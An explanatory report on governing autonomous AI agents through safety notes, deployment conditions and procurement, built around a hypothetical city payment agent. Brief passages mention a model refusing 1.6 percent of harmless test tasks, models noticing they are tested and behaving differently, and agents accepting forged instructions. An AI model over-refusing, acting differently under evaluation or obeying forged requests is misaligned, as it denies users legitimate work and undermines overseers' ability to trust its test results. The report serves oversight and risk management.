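# Safety documentation, deployment conditions and procurement standards for highly autonomous AI systems

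## The three instruments and the risk management they come from

A high-agency AI system pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world through tools, with little human direction. Organisations already use such systems to write software, answer customers and process documents. Because these systems can send a payment or delete a file before anyone has checked their work, developers, governments and buyers have turned to three instruments already used for other risky products. A release safety note is a document a developer publishes with a system to report its risks, tests, safeguards and limits. Conditional deployment is release or use allowed only while stated conditions hold. Procurement standards are the requirements a buyer writes into a tender or contract.

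This report tests the claim that organisations can manage highly autonomous AI with the instruments they use for other high-risk tools, such as drugs and vehicles. If the claim is true, safety documentation, deployment conditions and procurement standards should together reduce the risk to a level that somebody has examined and accepted.

### From model to agent

Definitions of "agent" differ from field to field, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) does not adopt one. Instead, each of its 30 products had to pass four tests. The product had to do most of its work without supervision (at the second of five autonomy levels or above). It had to pursue a high-level objective without step-by-step instructions, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own. It needed write access to a computer, so that it could make changes as well as describe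 them. It also had to handle vague instructions and new tasks. Write access matters most for safety because it lets an agent do harm directly. A chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code it has written.

In a hypothetical city, the finance office receives 50,000 supplier invoices a year, averaging $5,000 each, and buys an agent to pay them. The agent opens each invoice, compares it with the purchase order, updates the supplier's bank details when the supplier asks, and schedules the payment. It takes each of these actions through a tool, which *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes as software that lets an agent act on its environment.

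*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's government, describes such an agent as running in a loop. A large language model produces a plan for the next step, such as looking up the purchase order. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the result to the model as new input. This repeats until the payment goes out or the agent stops. Reid and colleagues use "plan" loosely, for output that resembles human planning, without making any claim about understanding or intent.

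On its own, the model has no memory between calls and no access to a bank account. It gets both from the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. (Reid and colleagues split this software into a "harness" that runs the loop and a "scaffold" that adds tools and memory. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, uses "scaffold" for all of it, including instructions and safety constraints.) The survey represents the agent as a pair, θ for the model's trained parameters and Σ for the scaffold, and the agent's behaviour depends on both. If the vendor later lets the city's agent change bank details, θ stays the same, but the agent is different and can lose the city money in a new way. A safety test of the model alone would miss the change.

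Several parties share responsibility for the result. The developer trains the model, and a vendor may build the agent on top of it. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed run on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so vendors often sell agents built on another company's model. The buyer pays for the agent and the deployer uses it; the city does both. A regulator sets and enforces rules. Affected third parties have no say in the purchase. They include a builder whose payment goes to a thief's account and the residents whose taxes cover the loss. European Union law has its own terms, which the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator, lists. A "provider" develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority.

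These parties know different things. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI Risk Management Framework, notes that developers often lack information about how customers will use a system, while deployers may not realise that their use creates risks the developer did not foresee. The city's vendor may have measured how often the agent misreads an invoice, but only the city knows how carefully its clerks check the month's accounts. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, conclude that a risk management task should go to an organisation that has the information and ability to do it, or has much more of either than the others.

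### The risk management loop

The routine for managing risk is decades older than AI agents. Standards divide it up differently, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Identify the hazards.
2. Estimate how likely each harmful event is and how severe it would be.
3. Reduce the risk with safeguards.
4. Accept or refuse what remains.
5. Monitor the system in use, and return to the first step when something changes.

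*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) follows the international standard ISO 31000 and puts a planning stage first, where the organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) also starts its analysis from a stated risk tolerance. This order is sensible because an organisation that sets its limit after seeing the risk estimate can always choose one that the estimate meets. Ziosi and colleagues find unsolved problems at every stage for frontier AI, and it is still disputed whether ordinary methods suffice.

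A hazard is a source of danger; risk includes the chance that it causes harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrate the difference with the ocean, a hazard that is very risky to cross in a rowboat but not in the liner Queen Elizabeth. They add that safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes, but never zero. For the city, the hazard is an agent with access to the bank account, and the size of the risk depends on the safeguards between the agent and the account.

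The simplest measure of that size is the expected loss:

expected loss per year = events per year × loss per event

The National Bureau of Standards' *Guideline for Automatic Data Processing Risk Analysis* (1979) gave US federal agencies this formula for their computer systems. Insurers use the same formula, and the actuarial text *Basic Ratemaking* (2016) gives the average loss per unit of exposure as frequency times severity.

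Suppose the city worries about two events. The first is that the agent pays an invoice twice, which happens 20 times a year and costs $5,000 each time. The second is that the agent complies with a thief's forged request to change a large contractor's bank details, which the city guesses would happen once in ten years and cost $1,000,000. The city then adds an approval point for every change of bank details, where the agent must wait for a person to agree. It assumes that the person catches nine forgeries in ten.

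| Event | Events per year | Loss per event | Expected loss per year | With the approval point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double payment | 20 | $5,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Diverted payment | 0.1 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | | | $200,000 | $110,000 |

The $110,000 in the last column is the residual risk, which is what remains after safeguards are in place. The approval point reduces expected loss by $90,000 a year, so on this measure it is worth having if the staff time costs less than that. If the city decided beforehand to tolerate up to $150,000 a year, it can deploy the agent. If the residual risk were above that limit, the city would have to add safeguards or do without the agent. NIST recommends halting development and deployment of a system that presents an unacceptable risk until the organisation can manage that risk.

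Twenty double payments in 50,000 is a success rate of 99.96 percent, so the flaw looks minor. Reid and colleagues distinguish capability, which is success under given conditions, from reliability, which is consistent success across repeated trials. The figure in the "events per year" column depends on reliability, and an impressive demonstration provides little evidence of that.

The frequency of diverted payments is harder to estimate, because the city has no record of them to count from. In 1979 the National Bureau of Standards considered nearly the same case, an imagined payment system in which between a hundred and a thousand people know that they can change a recipient's address without detection. It argued that common sense puts the frequency between once in three years and once in a hundred days, and that the number of people who know helps to settle where in that range it falls. It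 also held that estimates within a factor of ten are good enough in most cases. That is probably right for choosing between safeguards, but it can be much too loose for deciding whether to accept or refuse. If forgeries would succeed once a year instead of once in ten years, the residual risk is $200,000 and the city should refuse. The Bureau could also count insiders, whereas an agent that reads incoming mail may expose the same weakness to anyone able to send the city an invoice.

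Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by consequence because it can give a rare disaster the same value as a frequent nuisance, as in the first two rows of the table before the approval point. A finance office can budget for twenty small errors a year, but losing a million at once may stop a building project. They instead define risk as a full list of scenarios, each with its probability and consequence, including a category for scenarios nobody has thought of, which also needs a probability. This category matters more for an agent than for most machines, because a general-purpose system with write access can do many things that its buyer never listed. Expected loss is still useful for comparing safeguards, provided the city also looks at the worst single loss.

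### Where the instruments fit

Barrett and colleagues place system cards (a kind of safety note issued at release), staged release and go/no-go decisions within NIST's existing framework, so at least in principle, the risk management cycle can accommodate them.

The release safety note reports the hazards, the estimates and the residual risk to people who did not do the analysis. It resembles a drug label, which lists what a medicine is for, who should not take it and what side effects to expect. Kaplan and Garrick count awareness of a hazard as a safeguard, since a hole in the road is less dangerous to a driver who knows about it. NIST also expects that having to document residual risks will make providers think them through. Neither benefit is automatic. If the vendor's note warns that the agent often accepts forged requests, the city's risk falls only if someone in the finance office reads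 the warning and adds the approval point.

That approval point is an example of conditional deployment, which belongs to the steps of reducing and monitoring risk. A familiar counterpart is a learner driver's licence, which permits driving with a supervisor in the car and which the authorities can withdraw. Conditional deployment depends on this power to withdraw permission, which AI developers can give up. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* warns that once a developer openly releases a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), the developer effectively cannot shut down the systems that others build with them. The developer can then no longer enforce conditions that depend on its control of access, though a deployer such as the city can still restrict its own agent.

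Procurement standards resemble a fleet buyer's specification. A firm ordering 500 vans can require automatic braking and a service record, and can buy elsewhere if the maker refuses. In the risk management loop, this is the buyer's decision to accept or refuse the residual risk. Buyers have reason to make that decision themselves, because without defined tolerances it can be unclear what residual risk a developer considers acceptable, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' own safety policies, observes. NIST's framework doesn't prescribe a tolerance either, so the city has to set its $150,000 tolerance itself.

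### How the instruments reached AI

The written safety account came first. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with a record of one or two pages. It was a response to failures that surfaced only after release, such as commercial face recognition that could not detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT. A model card has nine sections, covering topics such as intended use, test data and results for different groups of people. Warning labels on food and toys inspired the part on uses to avoid. The two worked examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Neither model could take actions, and the card has no section for tools or permissions.

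Conditional release had its first prominent trial in the same year, with OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI feared that people would use the model for fake news and automated abuse, so it released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). Between releases, OpenAI monitored online forums and worked with four outside research institutions on misuse, detection and bias. It found discussion of misuse, which had declined by May, but no direct misuse in public forums.

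This is weak evidence that staging worked. There was no comparison case, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not easily see what states or skilled criminals were doing. Outsiders also rebuilt the model, and one group published a similar one before the nine months were over, so the delay could last only as long as others could not or would not copy the work. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that the episode divided opinion and that some experts still recommend the method. It also describes a clearer failure in 2022, when Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked after 12 days. For models that stay on the developer's servers, staged release now usually means opening access to a few users before the rest.

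In 2023 developers began setting conditions for models before building them. Anthropic called its version a responsible scaling policy, and the name spread. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), published days before the first international AI Safety Summit, described the common pattern: developers fix risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, assess the residual risk, and prepare to pause if the safeguards are not ready. The document listed optional practices. It also acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for any fixed set of tests to detect every risk reliably.

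Legal duties followed from 2025. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models started to apply on 2 August 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide by the law firm DLA Piper. California enacted a frontier AI law, SB 53, in September 2025.

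## Deciding which AI systems need stricter handling

Safety notes, approval points and long contracts require money and staff time. A city that demanded all of them for its spelling checker would have less money and time left for its payment agent, so it has to sort its systems first. Legislators sort systems by the computing power used to train them, their tested abilities, or the job they do. Researchers sort agents by how independently they work. The city's payment agent is a useful test of these methods because several of them would not select it for stricter handling.

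The city has now decided how the agent will work. It will read all 50,000 invoices a year, or 200 per working day. It will take about ten actions on each, such as opening the file or looking up the purchase order, for a total of about 2,000 actions a day. It will issue payments of up to $5,000 on its own. For larger invoices, it will prepare the payment and a clerk will release the money. A person must still approve any change to a supplier's bank details.

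### Autonomy levels and agency criteria

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to work without its user. Each of its five levels is named after the role left to the user. The last column applies the levels to the city.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The city's agent at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and calls on the agent for help | A clerk processes invoices and asks the agent to find a purchase order |
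| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over | Clerk and agent split the day's invoices, and the clerk can edit the agent's entries |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives expertise and preferences | The agent processes the batch and asks how to treat odd cases |
| 4 | Approver | Agrees or refuses at specified risky steps | The agent pays small invoices but stops for large ones and for new bank details |
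| 5 | Observer | Watches | The agent pays everything and the clerk reads the log |

The city's setup puts the agent at level 4. The user gives up a good deal of control between levels 2 and 3. A level 2 user, or collaborator, can take over the agent's work at any moment, whereas a level 3 user, or consultant, may only be able to pause the agent, send it messages and ask for changes.

The essay argues that autonomy is a design decision by describing one imagined research assistant at each level, with the same model, tools and computer throughout. Autonomy doesn't have to match capability, since even a very capable model can be designed to ask before each step and a weak one can run unattended on a simple task. This helps the city as a buyer, because it can ask for level 2 or level 4 from the same product. But the argument rests on imagined scenarios and gives no estimate of how much more often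 things go wrong at level 4.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for organisations that build their own agents, adopts these levels and calls for more rigorous controls at higher ones. This is a reasonable default, but the level alone can mislead. *Levels of Autonomy* separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can use only a calculator may do little damage even if it runs all day without supervision. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has less autonomy but more agency, and may well be more dangerous.

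The wording can also mislead. In *Levels of Autonomy*, the "user" may be another AI agent, so a vendor could sell a level 4 product in which software gives the approvals. If the city wants a person to approve, it has to specify that in the contract. Other scales use the same words differently. On the scale of Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces, level 2 is "AI as a consultant", a system that acts only when a human invokes it. In the table above, the human is the consultant and the agent does most of the work. A city that asks for a "consultant-level" agent in a tender could get either kind of system.

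Staufer and colleagues used four tests to choose products for their index: autonomy, goal complexity, environmental interaction and generality. The city's agent easily passes the first three, because it works at level 4, makes about ten tool calls per invoice and has write access to the payment system. It may fail on generality, because it handles only invoices. Staufer and colleagues also left out agents built for a single field and tools that companies use only internally. Excluding such systems suits a catalogue of the most widely used general products, which is what they were making when they cut 95 candidates to 30. It would be a mistake in a safety filter, because a wrong payment by a narrow agent costs just as much as one by a general agent, even though the narrow agent has fewer ways to behave unexpectedly.

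### What the scales leave out

An autonomy level gives no information about how much an agent can spend. The city's limit of $5,000 per payment sounds modest, but it does not limit the total. If a fault turned every action into a payment, the most the agent could pay out in a day would be:

2,000 actions × $5,000 = $10,000,000

The city decided earlier to tolerate an expected loss of $150,000 a year. Thirty wrong payments at the limit would cost that much, and a system that takes 2,000 actions in an eight-hour day could make them in about seven minutes. This worst case is probably rare, but it shows that spending power has to be measured per day as well as per payment.

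Reversibility matters as much. An honest supplier who is paid twice will normally return the money or deduct it from the next bill, but a thief will not. Reversibility also depends on how soon someone notices the mistake. If the bank can recall a payment for only a few days and the clerks check the accounts once a month, the payment is in practice irreversible.

Credentials are the passwords and keys an agent uses to log in to other systems. An agent with its own narrow account can do only what that account allows. If the vendor saves time by giving it a senior clerk's login, it may also be able to open payroll. An agent whose credentials let it change a contractor's bank details can cause the worst event on the city's list without breaching the $5,000 limit, because the change itself spends no money. The loss comes weeks later, when a clerk releases a genuine $1,000,000 payment to the wrong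 account. The city therefore has to keep the approval point for changes to bank details, whatever the spending limit is.

The number of copies running also matters. If the vendor starts ten copies at the end of the financial year and the limits apply to each copy, the daily maximum becomes $100 million. Ten copies of one agent are also more likely than ten clerks to make the same mistake, such as accepting the same forged letter.

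### Training compute

Governments have mostly used simpler measures. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as an addition or multiplication). A "frontier developer" is one that has trained or started training such a model, and a "large frontier developer" is one that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

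Compute is an attractive trigger because a developer can calculate it before training starts. It was supposed to track ability closely enough to identify the most advanced models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, gave strong evidence that it no longer does. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin (机器之心), in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线* (2026), reports that he also thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

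The statute counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding successful outputs) or other material change that the developer makes to an earlier model. If a developer uses 6 × 10^25 operations for the first run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 9 × 10^25 and the model is below the threshold. If the developer later trains the same model with another 2 × 10^25, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the new version is a frontier model.

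This way of counting does not fix the trigger in Anthropic's case, because the company's figures already include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The statute's list also omits the experiments behind a model and the compute used to generate its training data. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and much of it goes to work of this kind. A developer could therefore use far more than 10^26 operations in developing a model that counts as small.

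It would be wrong to conclude that SB 53 exempts Anthropic. Kaplan wrote "most", which leaves room for models above the line, and a commenter on backslashN's post guesses that the Mythos and Fable models are among them. One such model is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and so is starting to train one. The exemption applies model by model. For a Claude model below the line, the developer has no duty under SB 53 to:

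- apply its published safety framework to the model
- publish a transparency report when it releases the model
- send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from using the model internally
- report a critical safety incident involving the model, though the statute encourages it to

A developer whose models all stay below the threshold has none of these duties. The law also does not cover the city's vendor, however dangerous its agent may be, because the vendor builds on another company's model and has not itself used 10^26 operations. The tools and permissions it adds do not count as compute.

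The legislature knowingly left some models out of the law. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, amendments made to address opponents' concerns excluded models below the compute threshold and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature also acknowledged in the statute's findings that models "behind the frontier" may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The bill's drafters expected any gap to open among weaker models, but Kaplan's disclosure points to one at the frontier, where the law was meant to apply.

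Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the compute threshold to 10^25, Jiqizhixin reports. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a federal bill using that figure would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Mondaq's *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* cites an earlier forecast that about 30 models would pass even the higher threshold by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Lowering the threshold would probably help for a while. But if better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a strong model needs, strong models will eventually fall below 10^25 too, and more small companies will have been covered in the meantime.

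California has a slow procedure for revising the definitions. The California Department of Technology must recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. The department can only recommend, because the amendments also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. It stopped taking public comments for the first review on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article. Among other things, it must consider how early a developer can tell whether the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two but badly on verification, since Anthropic says outside estimates of its training compute have usually been too high.

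### Tested capability

The alternative is to test what a model can do. SB 53 already requires this, but only of large developers and only for models above the compute threshold. These developers must define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk and assess their models against them.

Kaplan's article offers some of the best evidence for using direct tests instead of proxies. He was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had proposed that labs pace themselves by limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. By Jiqizhixin's account, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss (0.876) than its o3 model (0.902), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Yet o3 scored higher on Anthropic's internal index, which combines many benchmarks, with 149 to GPT-4.5's 137. Radar Digital's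 *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the two companies' results come from different data and test settings, but that matters less here because both models are OpenAI's.

Kaplan also argues that a developer can make its pretraining loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers do not buy a model for its loss. To lower its score on a broad capability index, however, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the result. This seems right for a general index, but it is less convincing for a narrow dangerous skill, such as help with weapons, which few customers would miss.

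Capability tests have their own weaknesses. Developers get the results only after training a model, so they cannot know beforehand which rules will apply. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit of four of its recent models, Fable 5.2 scored best but also showed the most awareness of being tested. A sensible compromise is to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which developers must test, and the test results to decide how strictly they must act. SB 53 already has this structure, but its compute threshold is now too high for it to work.

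Both measures are inadequate for the city because they describe only the model. If two agents use the same model, the result is the same even when one can pay invoices and the other can only read them.

### Context of use

Some governments classify AI systems by what they are used for. The US Office of Management and Budget did this in memorandum M-25-21, issued to federal agencies in April 2025. An AI system is "high-impact" under the memorandum when its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs and government services.

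For such a system the agency must follow a set of minimum practices. It has to test the system before use, assess its likely impact in writing, and monitor it once it is running. It has to train the staff who operate it and keep adequate human oversight. People affected by a decision must have a way to appeal, and the agency must seek feedback from users and the public. Agencies had until April 2026 to put these practices in place. An agency that cannot meet them must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. (A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing.)

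If a caseworker approves whatever the software recommends, the software's output is still the "principal basis" for the decision, so adding an approval step does not necessarily take a system out of the category.

The EU's AI Act also lists high-risk uses, including deciding who qualifies for public benefits, judging people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, and several uses in policing and border control. The Act as adopted applied most of the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A deployer should check the text in force before planning around these dates.

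Buyers can easily apply lists of uses because they know what they want the system for. But these lists focus on harm to people's rights and safety, and money lost from a city's own account is mostly a different kind of harm. Paying supplier invoices is not on the EU's list, and it probably would not count as high-impact under M-25-21, which binds only federal agencies.

### Sorting the payment agent

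The city therefore needs its own rule. A simple one would require strict handling for any system that does a job on one of the official lists or could lose more than $150,000, the city's yearly tolerance, before a person noticed. The table applies this rule to the payment agent and three variations on it, all using the same model.

| Version | Listed use? | Most it can pay out in a day without a person | Handling |
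|---|---|---|---|
| Pays supplier invoices up to $5,000 | No | $10 million | Strict |
| Reads invoices and flags errors for a clerk | No | $0 | Ordinary |
| Pays invoices, ten copies running | No | $100 million | Strict |
| Reads benefit claims and recommends who qualifies | Yes | $0 | Strict |

The read-only invoice agent moves to ordinary handling because, without write access, it can no longer spend money or change bank details. It can be just as autonomous as the paying version, working through the whole day's invoices unattended.

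Ordinary handling still requires some care. *Defining AI Agents* warns that people can rely too heavily even on agents at the lowest level of autonomy, and a clerk who pays every invoice the agent has not flagged is in effect letting the agent decide. The agent also reads suppliers' bank details, so the city should make sure that it cannot send them anywhere. Read-only access does not justify ordinary handling when the job is sensitive. The agent in the benefits example cannot spend money, but a family may lose its housing support because of what it recommends.

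The first two rows may differ by only a single permission in the vendor's settings. The city should repeat the sorting whenever somebody changes the agent's permissions, credentials or number of copies, as well as when the vendor installs a new model.

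## Writing a release safety note

The city's payment agent needs strict handling, starting with a release safety note. The developer usually publishes a system card for the model, but the city also needs a safety note from the vendor that covers the whole agent.

Anthropic, for example, says its system cards cover capabilities, safety evaluations and risk assessments. The framework it published to comply with California's law covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; and loss of control. The last two concern how a model behaves as an agent, so a vendor should check how a developer handles them before choosing a model. None of these categories covers an ordinary error such as paying an invoice twice.

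### The legal minimum

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report on its website no later than the day it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must give:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
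- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could fit all of this into a hundred words without giving any test results. Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, how far third-party evaluators were involved, and the other steps they took under their own safety framework. A developer can put everything in a system card instead of a separate report.

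According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws define "catastrophic" risk almost identically, as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The worst loss on the city's list, a $1,000,000 payment to a thief, is a thousandth of the property damage threshold.

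Developers may redact their reports where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The statute gives large developers more discretion over when a changed model needs a new report, because they set out in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

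The duty is deliberately light. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. AEI considers mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53's purpose as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. That aim is sensible, but the seven basic items provide almost no evidence. Most of the value has to come from the large developers' summaries, and the statute does not specify how detailed these must be.

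New York and Illinois copied California's seven items and four summaries almost word for word. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and the final, amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Illinois's governor signed that state's act on 6 July 2026 (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026).

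The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a start date of 1 January 2028 for the safety framework and the audit, but gives the transparency report no start date of its own. A cautious developer would therefore publish reports from 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, however, lists the report among the duties that begin on 1 January 2028.

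| Rules | Start | What they add to California's report |
|---|---|---|
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | No new items in the report. Large developers must describe their safety framework "in detail" and file a statement of ownership and contacts |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 | Summaries in a machine-readable format; a yearly independent audit, which the developer must publish with any redactions |
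| EU Code of Practice | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 | A much longer Model Report, sent to the regulator |

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is one way for a developer to show that it meets the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) sets out what the Model Report must contain when a model poses systemic risk. The developer must explain why it considers the risks acceptable, what safety margin it allowed, and which foreseeable circumstances would invalidate that reasoning. It must link to reports by outside evaluators or justify having none. It must also include five randomly selected inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. For an agent, these can be trajectories, the step-by-step records of a run. Random selection matters because a developer choosing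 its own examples would be tempted to show the successes.

The public gets much less information than the regulator. A developer has to publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A vendor that builds on the model can also ask the developer for documentation, including approved uses and the software the model depends on, and should normally receive it within 14 days.

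None of these rules requires the city's vendor to write anything, so the city will have to ask for a note itself. Like California's rules, those in New York and Illinois don't cover companies that only build on other developers' models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms this for New York.

### What to put in the note

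The most detailed public checklist for reporting test results is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. They designed it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge but expect it to be fairly simple to extend to other fields. STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a vendor could satisfy every item while describing a poor test. The checklist is still useful because clear reporting lets a reader see that the test was poor.

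The note should begin by identifying the agent's exact configuration, since the rest of the note applies only to that configuration. A product name is too vague. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models groups of simple tasks and estimated the share of groups each model would get entirely right on every try. The estimate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 80.5 percent at high reasoning effort and 63.1 percent at low effort. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 67.6 and 35.3 percent. A vendor could lower the reasoning effort to save money without changing the model's name.

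The model can also change without any action by the vendor. By the time Kelly and colleagues ran their tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The note should therefore give the exact model version, the reasoning setting, the scaffold version, the tools and the permissions.

The note should define intended uses narrowly enough that a clerk can tell whether a case qualifies. "Pays invoices of up to $5,000 that match a purchase order" is specific enough, but "automates accounts payable" is not. For each prohibited use, the vendor should state whether the software blocks it or only the contract forbids it. Otherwise, the city may read that payroll is prohibited and assume the agent can't open the payroll system, even if its login allows it to.

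The note has to describe the scaffold, tools and active safeguards used in the tests. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a developer can make a model look less dangerous than it is by reporting only results obtained with safeguards on, since somebody may later find a way around them. The vendor should test the agent with safeguards on, to show how it ordinarily performs, and with them off, to show what they prevent. The vendor should also describe any changes to a published test. For example, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology test into an open-ended one for its o3 model, which made the test harder and more realistic but made the results difficult to compare with other scores.

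The note should give the number of cases behind each result, because "99.96 percent accurate" could describe one failure in 2,500 invoices or 40 in 100,000, and the second is much stronger evidence. The vendor should also explain what it counted as a failure. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6 percent of its runs on the simple tasks. Kelly and colleagues scored these refusals as failures because the tasks were harmless, and counting them as correct would have raised the model's consistency score from 63.0 to 67.4 percent. A payment agent that stops and asks a clerk takes some staff time but loses the city no money, so the note should report correct payments, wrong payments and stops separately.

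If another model graded the results, the note should identify it and report how closely its grades matched human grades. Kelly and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader and had Claude Fable 5.2 recheck the failures. Only about 3 percent of the answers marked wrong looked defensible. This suggests that few of the failures were unfair, but it doesn't measure how often the grader accepted a wrong answer. For payments, accepting a wrong answer is the worse mistake because it hides errors that cost money.

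For each safeguard, the vendor should state what it prevents, who operates it and whether anyone has measured its effect. The city is still guessing that approvers catch nine forged requests in ten, and the note should say so.

A list of known failures is most useful when it describes patterns that the buyer can watch for. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73 percent of wrong answers to visual perception, and reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills. In 40 percent of the failed cases they examined, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. This matters to a city that receives scanned invoices, because one wrong digit can send a payment to the wrong account. Models also sometimes answered the familiar version of a question and missed a changed detail. An agent might similarly treat a credit note as an invoice, because the two can look much alike, although a credit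 note reduces what the city owes.

Some details would help an attacker, such as the exact wording that gets a forged letter past the agent. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers leave sensitive material out of the public report, show it to an independent third party, and include a statement from that party. The vendor could do the same with its forgery tests.

The entry on residual risk should give rates and the reasons for accepting them. The vendor doesn't know how many invoices each customer handles, so the customer has to convert the rates into money. The entry should also include a safety margin for problems the tests missed, as the EU Code requires, and state what result would show the conclusion to be wrong, as STREAM requires. For example, the vendor could write "we would withdraw this estimate after ten double payments in 10,000 invoices", which the city could then check.

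Readers also need to know who reviewed the note, what access they had and who paid them. STREAM adds how long the reviewers had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed about anything important, both of which vendors may be uncomfortable disclosing. Illinois bars an auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the findings. A small vendor could follow these rules even though the law doesn't apply to it.

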